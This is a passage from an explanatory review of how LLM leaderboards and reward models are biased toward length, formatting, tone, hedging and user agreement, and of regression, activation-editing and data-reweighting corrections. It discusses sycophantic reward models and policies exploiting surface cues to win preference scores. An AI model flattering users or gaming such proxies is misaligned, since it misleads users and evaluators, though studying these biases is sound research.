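Rewriting a response nearly always changes more than one thing. Researchers can instead leave the responses unchanged, use regression on many comparisons between them to estimate how much of the outcome is associated with length or formatting, and then subtract that part. This method needs no new text or votes, and it has become routine on leaderboards that rank language models.

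### Win rates at equal length

In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise their scores just by making a model wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded with a logistic regression:

log-odds(model beats baseline) = θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ(x).

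Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off, so an enormous difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

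Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.405. Its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.005, or a win rate of about 50 per cent, so the model seems to have won through length alone. (With the tanh, the length term is only 0.4 × 0.76, and the adjusted rate is 52.5 per cent.)

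But the figure of 0.4 can't be estimated from this model's own results, because its answers are always longer by the same amount. An advantage of 0.405 with no length effect fits the results exactly as well as an advantage of 0.005 with a length effect of 0.4. The invented reward models had the same problem with correctness and length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, with a small penalty on large values. If two explanations fit exactly equally well, that penalty would push φ to zero and leave the win rate at 60 per cent.

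Real models' answers vary more in length. To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives their win rates in per cent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
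| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral and much less well for the last two models. GPT-4 Turbo is the easiest case to interpret because it is compared with its own ordinary answers. If the prompts changed only length, and the correction removed all of length's effect, both controlled figures would be 50. The concise answers reach only 41.9, so either they left out something useful or the correction is too small, and the regression doesn't show which.

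Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena rankings did not control for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored longer answers more than human voters did, though the voters may have favored them too.

Some adjustments are large. GPT-4 from June 2023 went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and climbed 20 places. Its answers averaged little more than half the length of the baseline's, so the new figure estimates how it would score if its answers were 80 per cent longer. This extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve.

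Dubois and colleagues also tried to fool their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers then lost nearly every time, and an unpenalised regression attributed these losses to length, raising the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. The penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, raised the win rate by 40.8 points. The trick would not have helped GPT-4 on the leaderboard, where every uncut version had a controlled win rate above 30 per cent, but it shows that the estimate can be very wrong when short answers are also bad ones.

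### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the idea to human votes. They extended the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking:

log-odds(A beats B) = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each β is a model's strength. The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The length z is the difference in tokens divided by the sum of the two lengths, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33.

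All models share the same γ's, so votes on other models' answers can determine the effect of length even for a model that always writes long answers. In the invented example, the 0.4 could come from those votes. This approach assumes that extra length helps every model equally, whether the model fills it with examples or with repetition.

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after the adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length was the dominant factor. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. The table gives some of the coefficients, first with all the features in the regression and then with only emojis and tone.

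| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |

If the units are standard deviations, making an answer one standard deviation longer raises an even chance of winning to 55.9 per cent, and adding one standard deviation of headers raises it to 50.7 per cent. The tone coefficients are 50 to 80 per cent larger in the second column, presumably because enthusiastic answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. When two features are correlated, each one's coefficient depends on whether the regression includes the other.

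Tone is also part of what some users ask for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, and Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these negative answers were replies to requests such as "Roast me". Subtracting the effect of tone from votes on those replies would also remove some of the effect of content.

The site is now called Arena and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking has defaulted to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model since August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. This is evidence against using the same style coefficients for different tasks.

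In May 2026, Arena added terms to adjust for an answer's position and for which company made the model. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, which voters in the older sample described earlier did not. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown.

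Since July 2026, Arena has also published provisional scores for new models based on a reward model's votes. Arena's *autoeval scores* page reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with human votes for models released after the training data ended. The scores therefore forecast the ranking very well, but the correlation is little evidence about bias. A reward model trained on millions of votes would learn the voters' preference for long answers, and this would improve its forecasts.

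### Subtracting length from the reward

Dubois and colleagues suggested that their correction could also work for the rewards used in training. The simplest way to do this leaves the reward model unchanged and calibrates its scores afterwards:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − c(length of y),

where c is the average reward of responses of that length. Local regression can estimate c without assuming a straight line. To find c at 400 tokens, it fits a line to the rewards of responses around 400 tokens long, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at 400. It then repeats this for every other length.

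For example, suppose a 400-token response scores 3.2 and a 200-token response to the same prompt scores 2.9. If the average reward is 2.6 at 400 tokens and 2.0 at 200, the adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so the shorter response wins. Whether it should win depends on why the average rises with length. The average may rise only because some prompts, like the essay prompts described earlier, have both a high offset and long responses. In that case the adjustment wrongly penalizes length for a difference between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward and mean length before fitting the curve would avoid that error. A curve fitted to ordinary responses may also be wrong for the unusual ones that best-of-N sampling selects.

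Other methods build the correction into the reward model's training. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary, biased reward model. They then train a small second model to fit a curve that predicts those rewards from length, and use that curve to separate length from reward in the main model. A curve makes sense if the effect of length flattens beyond about 100 tokens, since a straight line would correct short responses too little and long ones too much.

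They report a more balanced relation between length and reward. Both best-of-N sampling and DPO produced less verbose responses with higher length-controlled win rates. Those win rates come from a regression that already treats the effect of length as an error, so they can't show whether users would miss the words that the correction removed.

ODIN, a method from 2024, has the reward model predict length and reward at the same time and separates the two, as Dubois and colleagues describe it. A basic version of this design gives the network two output layers, or heads, and writes the score as

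r(x, y) = quality head + length head.

Developers train the summed outputs of a quality head and a length head on preference pairs, penalise any correlation between the quality head's output and length, and discard the length head afterwards. The length head can fit the part of the labels that length predicts, so the quality head is less likely to learn it.

A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee that the two are unrelated, though. Suppose a quality head scores responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens at 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length is zero, yet anyone who knows the length knows the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. In the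 example, it is 0.92 bits if the three lengths are equally common. Their method, DIR, can be summarised as

maximise I(score; human preference) − λ · I(score; surface feature),

where I is the mutual information and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that DIR reduced biases towards length, format and sycophancy, and that policies trained on the resulting rewards did better on a range of benchmarks.

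A stricter penalty removes more of the bias but can also remove more of the quality signal. DIR's motivating example is that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive responses, which take more words. A reward model that scored only comprehensiveness would be acceptable by most standards, but DIR would still penalise it because its scores would carry information about length.

### Features that nobody listed in advance

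All of these methods need someone to name the feature first. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that searches for features automatically.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and subtracting one vector from the other describes how the two responses in a pair differ. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.
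2. A language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results don't match the feature's actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the preference label, with the difference in word count as a control.

The WIMHF study covered seven preference datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. Predictions from the features had an average AUROC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data. So about four features per pair capture roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. Many of the features concern content, so this fraction does not measure how much of preference comes from style. The table gives examples, with the change in win rate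 at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

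People preferred structured formatting fairly consistently, but tone had opposite effects on different sites. In Community Alignment, however, an estimated 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, so a correction based on the average preference for structure would be wrong for them.

WIMHF's 19 points for formatting on Chatbot Arena seem to contradict the site's own style control analysis, in which formatting hardly mattered once length was in the regression. The results probably differ because style control includes a term for the model that wrote each answer and WIMHF doesn't. If stronger models use more Markdown, WIMHF's coefficient for formatting partly reflects their strength. WIMHF also measures formatting as a single feature, while style control splits it into three counts, and the two analyses use different prompts. It would be hard to tell which number is the real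 effect of formatting without an experiment.

The result for sustainability shows why coefficients should not be taken at face value. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. Annotators seem to have been rejecting off-topic answers. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even when users ask about it.

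Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it does. They tested this for refusals and found that the feature their regression had identified did affect the reward model. A model trained on Chatbot Arena votes chose correctly on only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 training pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised accuracy to 46.2 per cent without harming the model's other abilities.

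UNMASK, the automatic search that Ravuru and Srivastava ran on RewardBench 2, uses text patterns instead of embeddings. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for more than five list items, and UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it predicts the label in each half of the data. The patterns it kept vary by subset. Length and formatting predict the rejected responses in the subset on staying focused, Markdown headers predict the label for factual questions, and a teacher-like opening predicts the chosen response in mathematics. For precise instruction-following, UNMASK kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

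The strongest association was in the safety subset, where an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of being the chosen response by 161. This association doesn't seem spurious, since refusing is usually the correct answer there. On Chatbot Arena, refusals had the largest negative effect. The same words can be a surface cue, a correct answer or an annoyance, and searching for patterns doesn't distinguish these cases.

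A strong pattern in the data may also have no effect on a model. In a separate test on models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found that a pattern of absolute words ("always" in one sentence, "never" in the other) multiplied the odds of a label by ten. They edited the pattern out to test whether the models depended on it, and neither of the two models did. They did not run this test on reward models.

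### What preference training changes

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken the features of a sparse autoencoder. The add-on was trained on UltraFeedback pairs to make the model give preferred responses a higher probability per token than rejected ones. An LLM then sorted the features into style (markup, lists, punctuation), alignment (honesty, safety, ethics) and the rest, and the researchers switched off the add-on's changes to one group at a time.

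| Condition | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without changes to either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, removing the style changes undid 58 per cent of the improvement in loss, and removing the alignment changes undid 1 per cent. In the larger model, the figures were 21 and 6 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards style as a proxy for quality. The evidence for this is much stronger in the smaller model. In the larger one, more than half of the improvement remained after both groups were removed, so that remainder must have come from features classified as neither style nor alignment.

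There is a more serious problem. The add-on wrecked the models' writing. The larger model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.7 per cent to zero. Training a new add-on without access to style features brought back only a little of this, with a win rate of 5.6 per cent. The experiment shows that changing style features is an effective way to lower this loss. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, which can lower the loss without producing gibberish. (Ferrao and colleagues changed a language model while it learned preferences; editing a reward model that has already learned them is a different technique.)

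### Longer because better

The evidence in this section is correlational, except for the label-reversal, pattern-editing and feature-switching experiments. Li and colleagues make this point about style control, using the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. A regression that includes length but not reasoning quality will attribute the effects of both to length.

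The formula from the word-frequency example shows how large this error can be. A regression that leaves out content estimates the length coefficient as roughly b + ck, where b is the true effect of length, c is the effect of content, and k is the rate at which content increases with length. Suppose voters don't care about length, so b is 0. If one standard deviation of content has an effect of 0.8, and content increases by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the coefficient in the invented example. The model that won 60 per cent of its comparisons could have won all of them by covering more of what users asked about, and the adjustment would still have cut its win rate to 50 per cent.

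If the model had padded its answers and voters had liked the padding, the votes, lengths and adjusted win rate could all have been the same as in the first case. Statisticians call the mistake in the first case over-adjustment, which means controlling for something through which the real effect operates.

Forcing a reward to be uncorrelated with length limits how well it can track true quality if quality itself correlates with length. Suppose that correlation is 0.6. A score uncorrelated with length can reflect only the part of quality that is also uncorrelated with length, so its correlation with quality can't exceed √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, however good the reward model is. The constraint may improve a score that mostly reflected length, but it would worsen one that already had a correlation of 0.9 with quality.

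These methods fall short partly because they aim for zero correlation between length and reward. That is the wrong target for a reward model that scores longer responses higher only because they are better. Counterfactual invariance, described earlier, is a better target, but testing for it requires edited responses, which regression was supposed to make unnecessary.

One way to reduce the problem is to measure content separately and include it in the regression. If the data include which answers are correct or how many of the user's questions each one addresses, the length coefficient no longer has to account for those differences. Arena took a step in this direction in July with a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Another way is to randomise presentation. Li and colleagues planned trials that would deliberately vary length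 and Markdown, so that neither would depend on which model wrote the answer or how much content the answer contained.

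## Can a bias be edited out of a trained reward model?

Regression needs only a reward model's scores. A developer who also has the model's weights can change the model's activations before it computes the score, without new votes or retraining.

### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues do this with null-space projection. They take the activation vector h from the final layer, at the last token of the response. For length, they average h over the verbose correct mathematics solutions described earlier, average it again over the concise ones, and subtract. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p:

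p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it) / length of that difference.

When the reward model later scores a response, they remove the part of its activation that lies along p:

h_edited = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, which they use everywhere except in one experiment on confidence, nothing is left along p.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (4, 5) for verbose solutions and (1, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has magnitude 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the final layer computes the score as 2h₁ + h₂.

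| Response | h | Score | Edited h | Edited score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | (2.2, −0.4) | 4.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 2.0 |
| Verbose and wrong | (2.6, 1.8) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |

The edit reverses the ranking because most of the wrong answer's score came from the length direction. But it also removes the part of any other feature that lies along p. If better reasoning moves an activation one unit along the first axis, it adds 2 to the score before the edit and only 0.8 afterwards.

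When the last step is linear, as here, the edit is the same as changing the final weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). A developer could save those weights and use the model as before.

### Results for length

The table shows three measures before and after Fein and colleagues removed the length direction. The first two, described earlier, are the gap between verbose and concise solutions and the pooled correlation on RewardBench 2.

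| Reward model | Gap (points) | Pooled correlation | RewardBench 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4 → 89.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8 → 77.9 |

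The gap shrank in every model, but the correlation fell only in DeBERTa. This would make sense if the four newer models were penalising padding, because removing a penalty raises the scores of long responses. Someone who checked only the correlation would conclude that the edit had made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse.

DeBERTa lost its bias, but its accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

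Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was smaller than 5 points and found that it was. But the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart, so a developer choosing between leading models would want a stricter test.

In best-of-N sampling on mathematics problems, the edit reduced the average within-prompt correlation between length and score, ignoring sign, from 0.076 to 0.007. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points while the other models changed by 0.2 or less. Subtracting a length curve, as described earlier, had removed most of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, but here it left an average correlation of 0.096, which is worse than no correction.

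### Hedged answers and stated confidence

Reward models also tend to penalise uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. On average, correct answers outscored wrong ones 22.6 points less often when the correct answer was hedged. After the researchers removed a direction for hedging, the penalty was between −3.6 and +1.8 points in every model.

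The edit made Skywork-Llama-8B favour hedging more often, especially on MMLU questions it had ranked wrongly. Before the edit, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one on 99.7 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it ranked wrongly. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4 and 33.7 per cent. The edited model therefore favoured needless hedging on about a third of the questions it had ranked correctly.

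The examples used to find the direction contain the same phrase as the test, so the edit might have affected only that phrase. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate expressed uncertainty in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where the edit had changed the winner. It rated the new winners 3.29 out of 10 and the old ones 2.40, so the edit also has a modest effect on other wording.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in scale. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Scale alone doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, but Lamparth and colleagues note that policy training depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty for drifting from the original model.

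To test stated confidence, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that result with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest on the questions it gets right.

| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
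|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, calibration doubled in Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell by more than half in the two Llama-based models. Those two started out the best calibrated, so the directions probably carried information about whether an answer was right. Half strength harmed none of the models. At α = 1.5 the formula reverses the component instead of removing it, and little calibration remains in any model. A developer would need answers of known correctness to choose the strength for each model.

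### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is ..." to the user's question, then removed a direction that separates responses agreeing with the user from responses that disagree. The table shows the results averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion when it knew the answer (%) | Accepts a right suggestion when it didn't (%) |
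|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

After the edit, every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. On the mathematics benchmark, the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

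Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the second column covers questions that the reward model gets wrong without a suggestion, and a model that ignored all suggestions would lose the benefit of the correct ones. A developer would want the model to give weight to the user's opinion when it is uncertain, but not when it can already identify the right answer. A direction that represents only agreement doesn't distinguish these cases. How much the loss matters depends on how often users are right.

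### Are some biases simple and others complex?

Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases, which one direction largely captures, while sycophancy and sensitivity to model style are complex. To support this with a separate test, they train a linear classifier to distinguish two classes of activation, remove the direction it used, and train a new classifier. If one direction holds the feature, the AUROC should drop from near 1 to about 0.5. The table gives the range across the five models.

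| Bias | AUROC, first classifier | AUROC, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Model style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Sycophancy | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

The results don't divide the biases neatly. Model style looks much like position, since both are moderately separable at first and close to chance after one removal. The most signal remains for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Editing also did little to reduce position bias in some models. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the spread in accuracy across answer positions on mathematics questions was 7.6 points before the edit and 7.7 after.

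The sycophancy figures measure something different from the others. The length classifier separates long responses from short ones, while the sycophancy classifier separates agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. A low AUROC for sycophancy therefore means that the model represents the two kinds of agreement similarly. Agreement could still lie along a single direction, but the edit would fail because that direction would represent both kinds.

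So "complex" seems to cover at least two problems. A feature may have no single direction, or it may have one that the developer needs to keep. The sycophancy results fit the second problem better. For model style, the only evidence is this separability test and the correlations described earlier, and neither shows what an edit would do.

### Editing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons throughout the network. On 500 examples, they correlate each neuron's activation at the last token with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words a response has in common with the prompt. Whenever the model scores a response, they set the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations to their median values. These neurons then have the same values for every response, so a difference in length cannot affect the score through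 them. An automated search set the number of edited neurons at 1.7 per cent of the total in GRM and 0.085 per cent in FsfairX.

They tested the edit on RM-Bench, which writes each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer has it in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. An unbiased model should be about equally accurate on all three. After the edit, GRM's accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8 to 49.0.

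Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy falls when style favours the correct answer. It does so partly because the edit changes so little. When GRM chose the best of five responses, the share of choices with more exclamation marks than the worst response fell from 67.6 to 61.9 per cent after the edit, but the share with more bold text barely changed. For FsfairX, the shares for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold all rose slightly.

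The researchers also used the edited models to label data for training policies. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent with GRM's labels, and from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent with FsfairX's. FsfairX's choices were no less biased after the edit, so reduced bias can't explain the second gain, though ordinary variation between training runs might.

### Editing named features

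SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model. It compares feature activations on 500 pairs of Markdown and plain responses to find features that are consistently stronger for Markdown. It sets the top ten to zero, decodes the result, and puts the edited activation back into the network.

After the edit, the accuracy of six Llama-based reward models rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard comparisons, but fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The gap between Easy and Hard remained large, perhaps because RM-Bench also varies length, which the edit did not target. The Skywork model in this test still scored 83.9 per cent on Easy and 56.5 on Hard.

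The choice of pairs matters more than the paper suggests. On the Skywork model, 100 pairs raised Hard accuracy by only 1.4 points, while 500 raised it by 9.2, although the paper describes the results as comparable with at least 100 pairs. Features found on one model also worked unevenly on others. Applied to a Tulu reward model, the Skywork features raised Hard accuracy from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent but cut Easy accuracy from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent and Normal accuracy from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent.

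Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent when they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at every edited layer. But this subtraction is a poor substitute for null-space projection. It removes the same vector from every response, including plain ones, at successive layers, so it can easily overshoot. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 20.8 per cent on Easy and rose from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent on Hard, which looks like a reversed bias. Fein and colleagues removed ordinary directions with far less damage.

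The features' names are also imprecise. One feature responds to the double asterisks around bold text, though its automatic label refers to "key features or attributes of items". Another responds to headers and code blocks in software documentation, so switching it off may affect the scoring of technical content as well as markup.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model from the start. Their model, SARM, discards the upper half of a language model and computes the score directly from the sparse features z:

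score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + zₙwₙ.

A developer can then change a preference by changing one weight. The feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, for instance. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose and other scores hardly changed. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when random weights replaced the pretrained encoder, so the sparse features did not reduce accuracy.

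This experiment strengthened a preference that the developers wanted. It didn't test whether setting the weight of a length or bold-text feature to zero would remove a bias. That might work less well, because preference training also changes the layers below the encoder, and those layers could carry information about length into features labeled as something else.

### Where is the bias?

Shinoda and colleagues found neurons that track surface features mostly in early layers, and in SteerRM, Sun and colleagues found formatting features mainly in layers 1 to 3. Both suggest that reward models process formatting as a shallow signal. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, where the borrowed autoencoders reconstruct activations well, so they could not have found formatting features in later layers.

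A language model has to register two asterisks early to use them, so finding them in the first few layers is weak evidence of where they begin to affect the score. A neuron can also track a feature without affecting the score. Editing neurons that track a feature left FsfairX's preferences almost unchanged, so either the bias also reaches the score by other routes or the search chose too few neurons.

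Null-space projection succeeds at the last layer, where the model combines everything into a score. This is consistent with the early-layer results, since a signal that enters in layer 1 can still be present in the last layer. The projection shows that some of the length effect passes through one direction there, but not which earlier layers produced it.

A successful edit also does not show that the direction represents length alone. A language model produced the verbose solutions when told to add explanation and context, so p reflects everything that differs between its long and short solutions.

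### Using internal measurements to change the data

*Patterning in Practice* uses a reward model's internals to decide how much each training pair should count, then trains a new model. The method samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each training pair, it checks whether the weights that lower the loss on that pair also lower the loss on a benchmark. The resulting measure is called a susceptibility:

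susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair loss − average training loss).

If a pair's influence on the benchmark loss is negative, giving the pair more weight should lower that loss. The researchers set a target for RM-Bench (higher loss on Easy, lower on Normal and Hard) and solved for weights that would move the losses that way. About 5 per cent of the 74,508 pairs received a negative weight, which the researchers applied by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

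Retraining Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted pairs raised its Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent and lowered its Easy accuracy from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4 to 76.0 per cent. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, but the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

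An advantage of this approach is that it lets researchers trace side effects to particular data. On safe questions that a model might wrongly refuse, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The cause seemed to be 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, largely because the preferred response was longer. Resetting these weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and kept the gain on Hard comparisons. Setting separate targets for each subject area avoided the drop but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

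Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but other models can reuse the weights. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Three of these studies use reward models built on Gemma 2 2B, so their results can be roughly compared. The last row is a baseline Shinoda and colleagues tested, which subtracts the length curve from the scores.

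| Method | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons set to medians | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| SteerRM | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 |
| Reweighted training pairs | 85.8 → 68.1 | 67.2 → 65.9 | 41.5 → 57.6 |
| Length curve subtracted | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 |

The length curve came closest to equal accuracy on Easy and Hard comparisons, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But it is not reliable, since on FsfairX it overcorrected, with accuracy of 59.6 per cent on Easy and 80.1 on Hard. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where both answers are written in the same style, changed by at most 1.3 points in any row, so none of the methods made these reward models noticeably better at judging such pairs.

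## Does removing one bias create another?

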